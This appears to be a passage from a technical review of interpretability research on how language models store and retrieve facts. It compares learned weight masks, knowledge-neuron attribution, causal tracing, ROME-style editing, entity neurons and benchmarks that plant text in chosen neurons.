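Newer models provide evidence that a network can arrive at one fact in several ways. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied which layers LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B need for prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". For each model, they used 2,000 prompts that it completed correctly, and proceeded in three steps:

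1. They looked for the earliest layer after which the vectors at the name need no further processing. To test a layer, they copied its output at the name into all later layers and checked whether the model still answered "German".
2. They then looked for layers that could be skipped before that point. The skipped layers received activations from a run with another name, such as Bill Gates, so they could not contribute anything about Merkel. The search always made the longest jump that preserved the answer.
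3. Finally, they repeated the search without the limit from the first step, which allowed it to use deeper layers.

The results, averaged over the prompts, were as follows. The number of steps includes the embedding as the starting point.

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer needed at the name | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Steps on the main path | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Prompts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
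| Last layer of the second path | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Steps on the second path | 9.5 | 10.5 |

For about a third of the prompts in each model, the researchers could also join the start of the main path to the end of the second one and still get the right answer. They consider their counts a lower bound on redundancy, because the search covers only a small number of the possible layer combinations.

These results are somewhat harder to explain away than suppression, because many changes can damage an answer, but a path has to produce the correct one while the skipped layers contain information about somebody else. The search could still find a path by chance in some cases, since it tries many jumps and only a few languages are plausible answers. Searching for a path that makes the model answer "French" for Merkel would help test this. If such paths were rare, the second paths to "German" would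 be much better evidence.

Hochman and colleagues are unsure whether the models use the second path in normal operation. It might be a remnant of training that only works when researchers feed it the right inputs. If a second path always took over when the first one failed, a mask that blocked only one path would not suppress the fact. Single masks do suppress facts in GPT-2 small, so either they interfere with several paths at once or the alternatives contribute little under normal conditions. The paths also consist of whole layers, so they cannot show whether several groups of weights within a layer hold the same fact.

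The GPT-2 masks may also act too late in the network to affect how the model retrieves a fact. In the newer models, the information about the entity is usually ready within the first quarter of the layers. If GPT-2 small worked similarly, it would retrieve the information by about the third of its twelve blocks, but the masks can only alter blocks 7 to 12. They would then affect only how the model uses the information. The models differ greatly in size and training, so this is only a possibility, but it would explain why so many different masks can suppress the same facts.

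### A null test

The evidence leaves three explanations for why different masks suppress the same facts. GPT-2 might store each fact several times, with each mask removing or damaging some of the copies. It might store each fact once but use it in a computation that masks can interrupt at many points. Or the search might be so flexible that it can find a mask that flattens the model's prediction after almost any prompt, whether or not the model has learned a relevant fact. More than one of these explanations could be true.

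One could test the third explanation by running the search on prompts that involve no fact, such as "A glorp is a". The suppression loss does not use the right answer, so the method would need no changes. The invented words should have as many tokens as the real ones, and the model should be about as confident in its predictions after them. One could then compare the masks from both kinds of prompt by their size, how much they lower the probability of the words the model originally favoured, and how much they harm performance on the control facts.

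If the masks for invented words were just as small and harmless, finding a mask for "A chart is a map" would not be evidence that the removed weights contain this fact. If the search failed on invented words, or succeeded only by removing far more weights or harming the control facts, its success on real facts would be stronger evidence that the removed weights contain them. The test is imperfect because GPT-2 assigns higher probability to some completions even for invented words, such as that a glorp is a creature or a game, although it has not learned what a glorp is from its training text.

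A second test would divide the maskable weights at random into ten parts of about 4.2 million each and search for a mask within one part at a time. Each part would be large enough, since an ordinary mask needs about half a million weights. If a particular small group of weights held the fact, the search should fail in parts that contain little of that group. If it succeeded in all ten, a mask's position would be almost no evidence of where the fact is stored.

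The trial with different layers is a coarse version of this test. Masks confined to the top three blocks suppressed the facts at least as well as masks that could use the top six, which suggests that suppressing the facts doesn't require removing any weights in blocks 7 to 9. The facts could still be stored below the top three blocks, since information from lower blocks has to pass through them to reach the output.

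The masks leave the first six blocks unchanged, so for any prompt the vectors leaving block 6 are the same with and without the mask. To distinguish blocked routes from missing information, researchers could train a simple classifier to predict the tail of a fact from these vectors and test it on facts it has not seen, with a baseline that gets only the word embeddings. If the classifier recovered "map" from the vectors for "chart" clearly more often than the baseline did, the network would have retrieved at least part of the fact before the signal reached any weight the mask could remove.

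## How neuron attribution and causal tracing locate a fact

Two methods for locating facts inside language models predate trained masks and are still widely used. Neuron attribution scores how much each feed-forward neuron contributes to the right answer. Causal tracing identifies which intermediate vectors carry enough information about the subject to restore the right answer. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) lists both among the usual ways of choosing where to edit a model. Neither method deletes weights or checks whether other facts survive, so the results can differ from a mask without contradicting it. The capital of Ireland can serve as an example for both methods.

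### Neurons that push the model towards "Dublin"

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied BERT-base, which has the same dimensions as GPT-2 small but fills in a missing word using the text on both sides. For the prompt "The capital of Ireland is ___", they looked for the neurons that make the model more likely to answer "Dublin". They considered only feed-forward neurons, and only their activations at the blank.

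The score of a neuron $u$ comes from a technique called integrated gradients:

$$\text{Attr}(u) = \bar n_u \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\, \bar n_u)}{\partial n_u}\, d\alpha$$

$\bar n_u$ is the neuron's normal activation on this prompt, and $P(x)$ is the probability of "Dublin" when the researchers fix the activation at $x$. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to its normal value. The integral is the average slope of the probability over this range, and multiplying it by $\bar n_u$ gives the change in probability. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 evenly spaced steps.

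Suppose the neuron's normal activation is 2. The probability of "Dublin" rises linearly from 0.10 to 0.50 as the activation goes from 0 to 1, then linearly to 0.60 as it goes from 1 to 2. The slopes are 0.4 and 0.1, so the average slope is 0.25 and the score is $2 \times 0.25 = 0.50$. Using only the slope at the normal activation would give $2 \times 0.1 = 0.20$ and understate the neuron's contribution. The mask search has this weakness because it uses the slope at a single point to estimate the effect of removing a weight.

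When only one neuron changes, the integral equals the probability with the neuron minus the probability without it, here 0.60 − 0.10. Setting the neuron to zero and running the model again would give the same number. But the actual computation probably departs from the formula. BERT-base has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, so scoring each one separately, with 20 steps and nine prompts, would take 6.6 million gradient calculations per fact. Dai and colleagues report 13.3 seconds per fact, so they presumably scaled many neurons together, such as a whole layer. Each score would then only estimate the effect of changing that neuron alone.

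A neuron can also score highly because it responds to the grammar or wording of the prompt. To filter out such neurons, the researchers use several prompts for the same fact:

1. They score all the neurons on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, they keep the neurons that score at least 20% as high as the top one.
3. They keep only the neurons that remain on more than 70% of the prompts.
4. They raise or lower the 70% in steps of 5 points until the facts of a relation have between two and five neurons each, on average.

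This procedure found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, most of them in the top layers. For the capital of Ireland, it found two neurons, in layers 9 and 10. The last step of the procedure guarantees a small number, although the number is often quoted as a finding. The experiment can show whether the chosen neurons matter for the fact and whether they differ between facts.

Dai and colleagues tested this on 27,738 facts covering 34 relations. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. If the model gave "Dublin" a probability of 0.60, suppression would typically lower it to about 0.43, and "Dublin" may well still be the top answer. Suppressing neurons chosen only because they were highly active lowered the probability by just 1.5% on average.

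Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared only 0.09. Nearly a third of the neurons for Ireland's capital may therefore also be involved in the capital of another country. The filter cannot remove these shared neurons, because every paraphrase keeps the relation. It also could not remove a neuron that promotes the word "Dublin" in any context.

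The researchers also collected web texts to see what activates these neurons. The average activation was 0.485 in texts that contained both the head and the tail of a fact, with the tail hidden, and 0.019 in texts that contained only the head, with a random word hidden. The two groups also differ in the kind of word hidden, which is always an answer such as "Dublin" in the first group but can be any word in the second. Neurons that help predict names of cities could therefore produce part of the difference. Hiding another city in the second group would be a closer comparison.

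### Restoring one vector at a time

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) developed causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find where a model carries information about a fact as it processes a prompt. It requires three kinds of run, illustrated below with invented probabilities.

1. **Clean run.** The model reads "The capital of Ireland is" and gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.60. The researchers save the vector at every word and layer.
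2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the vector for "Ireland" before the first block. The model can no longer tell which country the prompt concerns, and the probability of "Dublin" falls to 0.05.
3. **Restored run.** They add the same noise but replace the vector at one word and one layer with the one saved from the clean run. The rest of the computation continues from there, and the probability rises to 0.38.

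They repeat the third run for every word and layer. If $P$, $P_*$ and $P_{*,h}$ are the probabilities of "Dublin" in the three runs, with $h$ the restored vector, then

$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h} - P_*$$

In the example, the total effect is 0.55 and the indirect effect is 0.33, so this vector recovers 60% of what the noise destroyed.

Meng and colleagues applied the method to 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. Vectors in the top layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model is about to convert them into its answer.

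To find out which part of the block was responsible, they restored the feed-forward and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, the feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. At the end of the prompt, attention mattered more.

In a further test, they restored a vector at the subject but kept the feed-forward outputs above it at their corrupted values. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring vectors in higher layers still worked almost as well. Freezing attention in the same way did not produce this difference between layers. This is better evidence for the role of the feed-forward networks than a large recovery alone, because it suggests that the information in the early vectors has to pass through the middle feed-forward layers before it can help.

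From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle feed-forward layers detect the subject and add information the model has learned about it, and that attention in higher layers copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

A trace by itself identifies vectors, not weights. A vector at "Ireland" may restore the answer because an earlier layer has already retrieved the capital. To connect their account with weights, Meng and colleagues edited the second feed-forward matrix of one middle layer. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats this matrix as a memory that maps an input $k$ identifying the subject to an output $v$ encoding what the model knows about it. To replace "Dublin" with another city, ROME searches for an output $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer. It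 then computes an edited matrix $\hat W$ such that $\hat W k_* = v_*$ for the subject's input $k_*$, while changing the outputs for other inputs as little as possible.

On a standard set of 10,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the unedited model. Each edit generally makes slight changes to nearly all of the matrix's $6{,}400 \times 1{,}600$, or about 10.2 million, entries. The edits' success shows that one layer can control the answer, but it does not identify a small set of weights that held the old one.

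### The three methods compared

The table sets both methods beside the weight masks that Bayazit and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small.

| | Knowledge neurons | Causal tracing | Learned weight masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which neurons raise the probability of the answer? | Which vectors carry enough information to restore it? | Which weights can be removed so that the target facts fail and the controls survive? |
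| Unit | One feed-forward activation at the blank | One vector, or the output of attention or a feed-forward network, at one token | One weight, used at every token |
| Intervention | Scale the activation up from zero | Corrupt the subject, then restore the saved vector | Set all the selected weights to zero together |
| Control facts in the search | None, only paraphrases of the same fact | None | 9,751 facts for the WordNet masks, plus Wikipedia text |
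| Cost | 13.3 seconds per fact with nine prompts | One run for each token and layer, about 240 for a five-token prompt in GPT-2 XL | 40,000 training steps per set of facts |
| Result for one fact | About four neurons | A grid of recovered probabilities | No separate result, only a mask for a set of facts |

Causal tracing takes little compute because it needs no training or gradients. Mask training takes far more, but it is the only one of the three searches in which damage to other facts affects what the researchers select. A neuron that helps the model recall every capital can get a high attribution score for Dublin, but mask training discourages selecting it if the control facts include other capitals.

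A feed-forward neuron in GPT-2 small has 1,536 weights. The average WordNet mask removes 595,000 weights, about as many as 390 of these neurons contain. Four knowledge neurons in BERT-base, which has the same dimensions as GPT-2 small, contain only about 6,300 weights.

Much of this gap arises because the WordNet masks cover 14 facts on average. That is about 42,000 weights per fact, seven times as many as in the knowledge neurons for one fact. The masks also suppress facts more strongly. On WordNet, they raised the average perplexity from 162 to about 753, which cuts the typical probability of the right answer to about a fifth of its original value, while suppressing knowledge neurons lowered the probability by 29%. These two results come from different models and facts, so comparing them does not show which method finds the more important parts. The masked weights are also scattered over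 many rows and columns, so they do not make up 390 whole neurons.

Bayazit and colleagues compared their weight masks only with random masks and neuron masks. They did not run neuron attribution or causal tracing on their facts. One could test neuron attribution by scoring the neurons of GPT-2 small on a WordNet set, removing the top 390 and measuring perplexity on the same targets and controls. If removing these neurons suppressed the targets as well as the mask did but raised perplexity more on the controls, that would show what the compute-intensive mask training contributes. Counting how many masked weights belong to high-scoring neurons would also show whether the two methods find related parts of the network.

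### Why the methods point to different layers

Knowledge neurons lie mostly in the top layers, causal tracing points to middle feed-forward layers, and the weight masks are densest in attention. Each result depends partly on which parts of the model the researchers examined.

In GPT-2 XL, the masks could remove weights only from the upper 24 of 48 blocks. Meng and colleagues found the strongest effect at the subject tokens in layer 15, so the masks could not have confirmed that result. Dai and colleagues scored only feed-forward neurons, so they could not have detected a role for attention.

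The two methods also find their effects at different positions in the text. Dai and colleagues measured activations at the blank, where the model predicts the missing word, while the main effect in causal tracing appears at the subject. If attention brings the information about Ireland to the end of the prompt only in the higher layers, feed-forward neurons at that position cannot act on it in lower layers. We would then expect the same model to have knowledge neurons near the top and retrieve the fact lower down. BERT, unlike GPT-2, reads in both directions, so this explanation fits a comparison of the two models imperfectly, but the results need not conflict.

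The weight masks fit this account reasonably well. A mask that removes weights from the value matrices in attention could stop the model from copying "Dublin" to the end of the prompt without affecting how it retrieves the city. The result also depends on whether the mask removes weights or neurons, since Bayazit and colleagues' neuron masks were dense in the second feed-forward matrices as well as in attention.

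A fairer comparison would apply tracing and masks to the same facts in GPT-2 small, with the mask free to remove weights in any of the twelve blocks. The mask search worked badly when Bayazit and colleagues included all twelve blocks at once, so one could instead search three at a time and test whether masks in the blocks with the strongest tracing effects suppress the facts with less damage.

### Grammar can also come down to two neurons

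If a few neurons hold the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, the procedure for finding them should work less well for things that are not facts. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied it to grammatical agreement in BERT, as in "those horses" rather than "that horses". They used 1,000 sentence templates for 283 determiner-noun pairs.

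Attribution identified the same neuron for every pair with "these" or "those". It identified a second neuron for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that". Neither neuron was identified for pairs of the opposite number. Suppressing the plural neuron lowered the probability of other plural words, such as "both" and "several", and raised it for most singular ones. It also affected "scattered", which can describe a singular noun but more often comes before a plural. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence that the neuron reflects how often words occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

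Niu and colleagues also adjusted the threshold until two to five neurons remained, so the small number is expected. The procedure does not force the same neuron to recur across hundreds of pairs, however, so the plural neuron is a real regularity. Since grammar also yields a few influential neurons, finding them is not specific to factual knowledge. The grammar neurons and fact neurons also lay in the same top layers, and their scores were about equally concentrated.

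Niu and colleagues mainly object that these neurons rarely determine the answer. Suppressing the grammar neurons overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the right and wrong form. They cite success rates between 1.7% and 47.9% for editing facts through knowledge neurons, depending on the model and data set. They conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns of word use, which they call "token expression patterns", and that the rest of the network determines the final answer.

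The low rates are strong evidence against the idea that a handful of neurons contains a whole fact, but they are compatible with these neurons holding part of it. The probability of the right word can fall by 29% without another word becoming the most likely, just as some of the GPT-2 masks lowered the right word's probability without changing its rank much.

Niu and colleagues also questioned causal tracing. When they traced grammatical agreement, they could not distinguish an early stage at the subject from a late stage at the end of the prompt. They could not distinguish the two stages for many individual facts either, so the average over 1,000 facts can show two clear stages even though many of those facts do not.

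Tests of ROME checked whether its edits carried over to reversed facts and synonyms. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with Canada. After another edit made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. In the larger tests, the edits succeeded on at least 96% of the original prompts, but much less often on reversed facts and synonyms.

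This shows that ROME does not replace a fact in every form. It is weaker evidence about where the model stored the original fact, because a model may have learned "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" from different sentences and stored them separately. Checking whether the unedited model relies on the same parts to recall the fact in both directions would help distinguish an edit made in the wrong place from a fact stored in several forms.

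### Whether tracing shows where to edit

It seems natural to change a fact where the model stores it, and Meng and colleagues chose which layers to edit partly by using causal traces. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on single facts. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact, they traced the feed-forward outputs, restoring five adjacent layers at a time, and separately used ROME to insert a false answer at different layers.

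They measured the success of an edit by how much of the possible increase it achieved in the probability of the false answer:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

An edit that raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.60 scores 0.50, because it achieves half of the possible increase.

Rewrite scores were generally no higher in layers with strong tracing effects, which suggests that tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. In layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative, at −0.13. In most other layers, it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

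Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the contrast between the last layer and the rest. ROME achieved an average score of 99% in layer 6 and above 96% in every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left to explain within a layer. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. This left far more variation for the traces to explain, but they still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

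One of these goals, fact erasure, is close to what a mask does. The researchers changed the weights to lower the probability of the right answer instead of inserting a false one. Knowing where the tracing effect was strong helped very little there either. It helped clearly only when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is almost the same setup as the trace, and even then it explained just 3% more of the variation.

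Hase and colleagues distinguish between where a model carries information about a fact, which tracing concerns, and where an intervention can best change the model's output, which editing concerns. They therefore do not conclude that the traces are wrong. An edit to one layer could override information that other layers contribute. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so, which resembles the conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any middle layer could store it.

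The same reasoning limits what a mask can prove. If changing layers that do not store a fact can override it, removing weights that do not store it may also suppress it. In that case, a successful mask would not confirm a causal trace that points to the same layers or refute one that points to different layers.

Niu and colleagues agree that causal traces are a poor guide to editing, but they reject the broader suggestion that understanding a model may not help researchers change it. They argue that ROME leaves out half of the mechanism that Meng and colleagues described, because it edits feed-forward weights but not attention. A method that accounts for the whole mechanism might benefit more from knowing how the model works. In practice, editing methods mostly still change the second feed-forward matrices of early layers, as *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* describes.

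### Finer choices of neurons

Causal tracing corrupts only the subject, so it may find where the model processes "Ireland" but miss what is specific to its capital. *Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what can go wrong. Models edited with ROME and a related method, MEMIT, to change the next Olympic host city from Tokyo to Los Angeles also tended to answer "Los Angeles" to other questions about the Games.

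Pan and colleagues choose neurons by how much each one directly raises the score of the answer:

$$c_{u,t} = n_u \cdot (w_{\text{out},u} \cdot e_t)$$

Here $n_u$ is the activation at the last token of the prompt, $w_{\text{out},u}$ is the vector the neuron adds, and $e_t$ is the vector the final matrix uses to score the answer token $t$. If a neuron's outgoing vector raises the score of "Dublin" by 0.3 per unit of activation and its activation is 4, the neuron contributes 1.2 to the score. This calculation needs no gradients, but it misses neurons whose output helps only after later layers have processed it.

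The method then changes the outgoing rows of the neurons with the highest contributions. The table below gives the results for edits to GPT-J. Its last two columns come from different tests of whether the model keeps its answers to questions the edit should not affect.

| Method | Gives the new answer | Other answers kept, first test | Other answers kept, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons | 18.1% | 80.2% | 80.6% |
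| ROME | 99.2% | 37.4% | 33.1% |
| MEMIT | 99.5% | 53.2% | 40.7% |
| Pan and colleagues | 99.8% | 84.2% | 54.2% |

The unedited model already gave the new answer in 21.5% of cases, so editing the knowledge neurons brought no improvement. This edit's high scores in the last two columns mean little, because an edit with no effect would also leave all other answers unchanged.

Editing this finer selection of neurons preserved other answers much better than ROME and MEMIT did. However, the method changes far fewer weights and uses a different training objective, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of selecting the right neurons. Applying the same edit to an equal number of random neurons in the same layers would test that benefit. The test questions also almost always keep the subject and change the relation, which is where methods based on tracing are weak. The edited model's text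 became more repetitive, with a fluency score of 546 compared with 600 for ROME and 612 for the unedited model.

To protect fluency, Pan and colleagues exclude the last few layers from the search, which they consider closely tied to language ability. Bayazit and colleagues exclude the lower half of the layers for a similar reason. Both precautions are sensible, but they prevent the search from locating any part of a fact in the excluded layers.

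Evidence also suggests that a method can preserve other knowledge without finding the right neurons. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) scores neurons on how well suppressing them removes the target knowledge and preserves other knowledge. A method by Pan is apparently an earlier version of this scoring for models that process images and text. Suppressing the neurons it selected preserved other knowledge best but removed less of the target knowledge, which the study interprets as a sign that these neurons are weakly linked to any specific knowledge.

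### Neurons that stand for a whole entity

Where a search ends up also depends on what the researchers hold constant. Dai and colleagues varied the wording and kept the fact. Yona and colleagues kept the entity and varied what the prompt says about it. They measured each activation relative to its average and spread on 399 general prompts, which gives a standardised activation $z$, and ranked the neurons by

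$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

A neuron with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 18, while one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 72. Neurons that respond to the name strongly and consistently therefore score highest.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of the 200 entities. The suppression test described earlier worked for 131 of them. Yona and colleagues then tested whether activating a single neuron could make the model recall facts about an entity the prompt did not name. They used 109 questions about these 131 entities, each with the right answer among the model's five most likely next words. In each question, they replaced the entity's name with "X", set the vector at "X" to an average over entities, and activated the chosen neuron.

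The right answer returned to the top five in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% when the researchers used only the average vector or a neuron belonging to another entity. They tried nine activation strengths for each entity and reported the best, which they acknowledge may inflate the result compared with using a fixed strength. That choice alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

It is less certain that each neuron represents an entity rather than a word. One neuron came up for most misspellings of Barack Obama's name, and another for versions of "Paris" in several languages, which suggests that they represent entities. But in the published list, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a top neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy. The researchers measured activations at the last token of each name, so a neuron that responds to the word "Madrid" could appear for both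 the city and the club.

These neurons probably do not contain the facts themselves. Yona and colleagues describe them as access points that put the model into a state from which later parts can retrieve facts about the entity. If GPT-2 had such a neuron for Ireland, suppressing it would block recall of Dublin and much else about the country. A mask with enough control facts about Ireland would have to leave that neuron intact and disrupt recall of Dublin elsewhere in the model. The causal evidence was weaker in the six other models, so this may not hold for language models in general.

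### Located parts can move during training

All of these methods describe a model at one moment, and further training may change which parts it relies on. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed this in Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They repeatedly measured how strongly the output depended on each connection between the model's matrices, and summed the changes since the start of fine-tuning:

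$$D = \sum_{i \to j} \left| I_{\text{now}}(i \to j) - I_{\text{start}}(i \to j) \right|$$

$I(i \to j)$ is the effect on the output when the researchers interfere with the connection from matrix $i$ to matrix $j$. The important connections changed substantially even for a task that the model had already mastered. Those involving attention changed much more than those involving feed-forward networks. Part of this difference could come from the number of connections of each type, because the formula sums the changes rather than averaging them.

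The researchers then fine-tuned models while allowing only the located matrices to change. On arithmetic, this worked barely better than training the same number of randomly chosen matrices. They got a clear advantage when they located the matrices after a full round of fine-tuning, then returned to the original model and trained only those. The first search had evidently missed matrices that became important during fine-tuning.

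The researchers expected the older approach to work better for factual knowledge because feed-forward layers change less. They tested this by training a model to forget either hazardous biology or the skill of continuing a repeated pattern.

| Matrices allowed to change | Biology: wrong answers | Biology: accuracy on other questions | Pattern: wrong answers | Pattern: accuracy on other questions |
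|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.5% | 46.7% | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Random selection | 71.6% | 44.1% | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Located before training | 73.6% | 45.7% | 95.5% | 36.7% |

Choosing matrices by localization rather than at random improved forgetting by 2.0 percentage points for biology and by 0.3 for the pattern. The larger gain for biology fits the proposed explanation, but it is modest. With only one body of knowledge and one skill tested, it is hard to know whether the difference comes from the type of task or from these particular examples.

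Yona and colleagues provide separate evidence that feed-forward locations can survive further training. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had nearly the same entity neurons as the original. The GPT-2 weight masks might stop working sooner because they are densest in attention. One could test this by fine-tuning GPT-2 on unrelated text, then checking whether a mask trained on the original model still suppresses its target facts and spares the controls.

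## Tests in which the storage place is known

A mask and neuron attribution could pick out the same parts of a model for the capital of Ireland and both be wrong in the same way, for example because both favour parts that affect many answers. If they picked different parts, the comparison would not show which was right. Boglioni and colleagues call it circular to treat the parts chosen by one method as the true location, because doing so only measures how well other methods agree with that one.

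Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing where a model will store new material. They train only selected weights on that material, then check whether a localization method finds those weights without being given their location.

### Planting a sentence in chosen neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) tested five methods this way in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, including two kinds of learned mask and the integrated gradients method used to find knowledge neurons. They describe the study as the first systematic and direct comparison of localization methods. Their masks cover feed-forward neurons rather than single weights, and they study text that the model reproduces almost word for word, not relational facts.

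The planted text consists of 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The researchers used two GPT-2 models and two from Pythia, a family of open research models. All four had learned from text released before 2021. For each sentence, the test, called INJ, has three steps:

1. Choose 0.1% or 1% of the feed-forward neurons at random, across all layers.
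2. Train only the outgoing weights of these neurons on the sentence until the average loss per token falls below 0.05, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 95% for the right token.
3. Let each method rank the neurons, and measure its recall, the share of the altered neurons among those it ranks highest.

Each sentence gets a fresh copy of the model and its own set of randomly chosen neurons. In GPT-2 small, 0.1% of the neurons is about 37, with 28,000 outgoing weights in total.

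The simplest method, Activations, scores neurons by their activity in a single run. Zero-Out removes one neuron at a time and measures how much worse the model predicts the text. Slimming trains a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each neuron. Hard Concrete trains a similar mask but adds noise during training.

### The Hard Concrete mask

In this mask, an entry of 1 keeps a neuron and 0 switches it off, the reverse of the GPT-2 masks. Let $a_i$ be the trainable number for neuron $i$, $u_i$ a random number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ the temperature. The mask entry $\bar m_i$ is

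$$\hat m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{a_i + \log\frac{u_i}{1-u_i}}{\beta}\right), \qquad \bar m_i = \min\bigl(1,\, \max(0,\; 1.2\,\hat m_i - 0.1)\bigr)$$

The noise has the same bell shape as in the GPT-2 search, and the second formula stretches and clips the score. With $a_i = 0$ and a temperature of 2/3, for example, the neuron is fully off in 17% of the training steps, fully on in another 17%, and scaled down in the rest. When the neuron is scaled down, its mask entry changes smoothly with $a_i$, so the search can use ordinary gradients instead of a straight-through estimator.

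The probability that an entry is above zero is $\sigma(a_i + 2.4\beta)$, where 2.4 comes from the amount of stretching. The search minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(a_i + 2.4\beta)$$

The first term measures how badly the masked model predicts the target text, and the second is the expected number of neurons in use. The goal is therefore to switch off as many neurons as possible while the model still reproduces the text. When the search ends, the neurons with the highest $\sigma(a_i)$ count as the location.

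This search looks for neurons that are enough to produce a text, so it is closer to the extra loss for stating facts that Bayazit and colleagues tried than to their main search. The search also has no term for control texts, so it too may select neurons that the model needs for language in general.

### How well the methods find the planted neurons

The table gives recall when the planted sentence is stored in 0.1% of the neurons. The first figure in each cell is recall when a method may name as many neurons as the researchers altered, and the second is recall when it may name five times as many. Picking neurons at random would give a recall of 0.1% and 0.5%, respectively.

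| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 51% / 96% | 50% / 64% | 46% / 86% | 29% / 56% |
| Slimming | 63% / 95% | 18% / 54% | 45% / 74% | 39% / 64% |
| Zero-Out | 57% / 92% | 15% / 31% | 16% / 26% | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 36% / 76% | 3% / 6% | 13% / 22% | 20% / 29% |
| Activations | 9% / 23% | 4% / 7% | 8% / 41% | 21% / 50% |

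For these figures, each method could pick neurons from anywhere in the network. Recall was generally higher when the methods had to pick the same percentage from every layer, because otherwise they favoured the lower layers. With that restriction, Hard Concrete found more than 80% of the altered neurons in three of the four models when it could pick 0.5% of all neurons.

Both masks beat integrated gradients in every model. Chang and colleagues think this is because a mask is trained on many neurons together, while the other methods score them one at a time. Results from the larger models support this explanation. Zero-Out measures exactly what happens when one neuron is missing, yet it falls well behind Hard Concrete in those models. In GPT-2 small, it does about as well as the masks.

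A method can have high recall and still select many wrong neurons. When it selects as many neurons as the researchers altered, its recall equals the share of its selections that are correct, so about half of Hard Concrete's selections in GPT-2 small are wrong. When it selects five times as many, it finds nearly all the altered neurons, but about four fifths of its selections are wrong. In an ordinary model, nobody knows how many neurons to select.

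The true precision could be somewhat higher, because a sentence may not need all the neurons set aside for it, and some of the neurons the methods miss may store none of it. Chang and colleagues tried to limit this problem by planting the sentence in fewer neurons.

The test may also be too easy. Forcing a whole sentence into 37 neurons may give them unusually large weights, which a method could pick up without detecting the sentence itself. To check this, one could run each method on the altered model with a different text that the model already knew. If the altered neurons still ranked near the top, the method would be detecting the alteration rather than the memory.

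### Deleting text learned in pretraining

The second test, DEL, uses text the models have already memorized. Chang and colleagues collected 505 passages for each Pythia model and 105 for GPT-2 XL, including poems, web addresses and Bible verses. They set aside five passages per model for tuning. Nobody knows where the models store these passages, so the researchers removed the selected neurons and measured the damage.

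The model reads the opening of a passage and then predicts each remaining token from the correct text before it. Accuracy, the share of these tokens it predicts correctly, was about 99% before any neurons were removed. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after removing 0.5% of the neurons. The first figure is for the target passage and the second is for the other memorized passages.

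| Method | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | −57.1 / −4.8 | −53.2 / −10.5 | −57.7 / −14.7 |
| Slimming | −57.8 / −6.4 | −45.1 / −7.0 | −48.7 / −11.3 |
| Zero-Out | −46.1 / −4.8 | −25.9 / −2.5 | not run |
| Integrated gradients | −40.8 / −3.4 | −30.3 / −2.1 | −32.3 / −4.9 |
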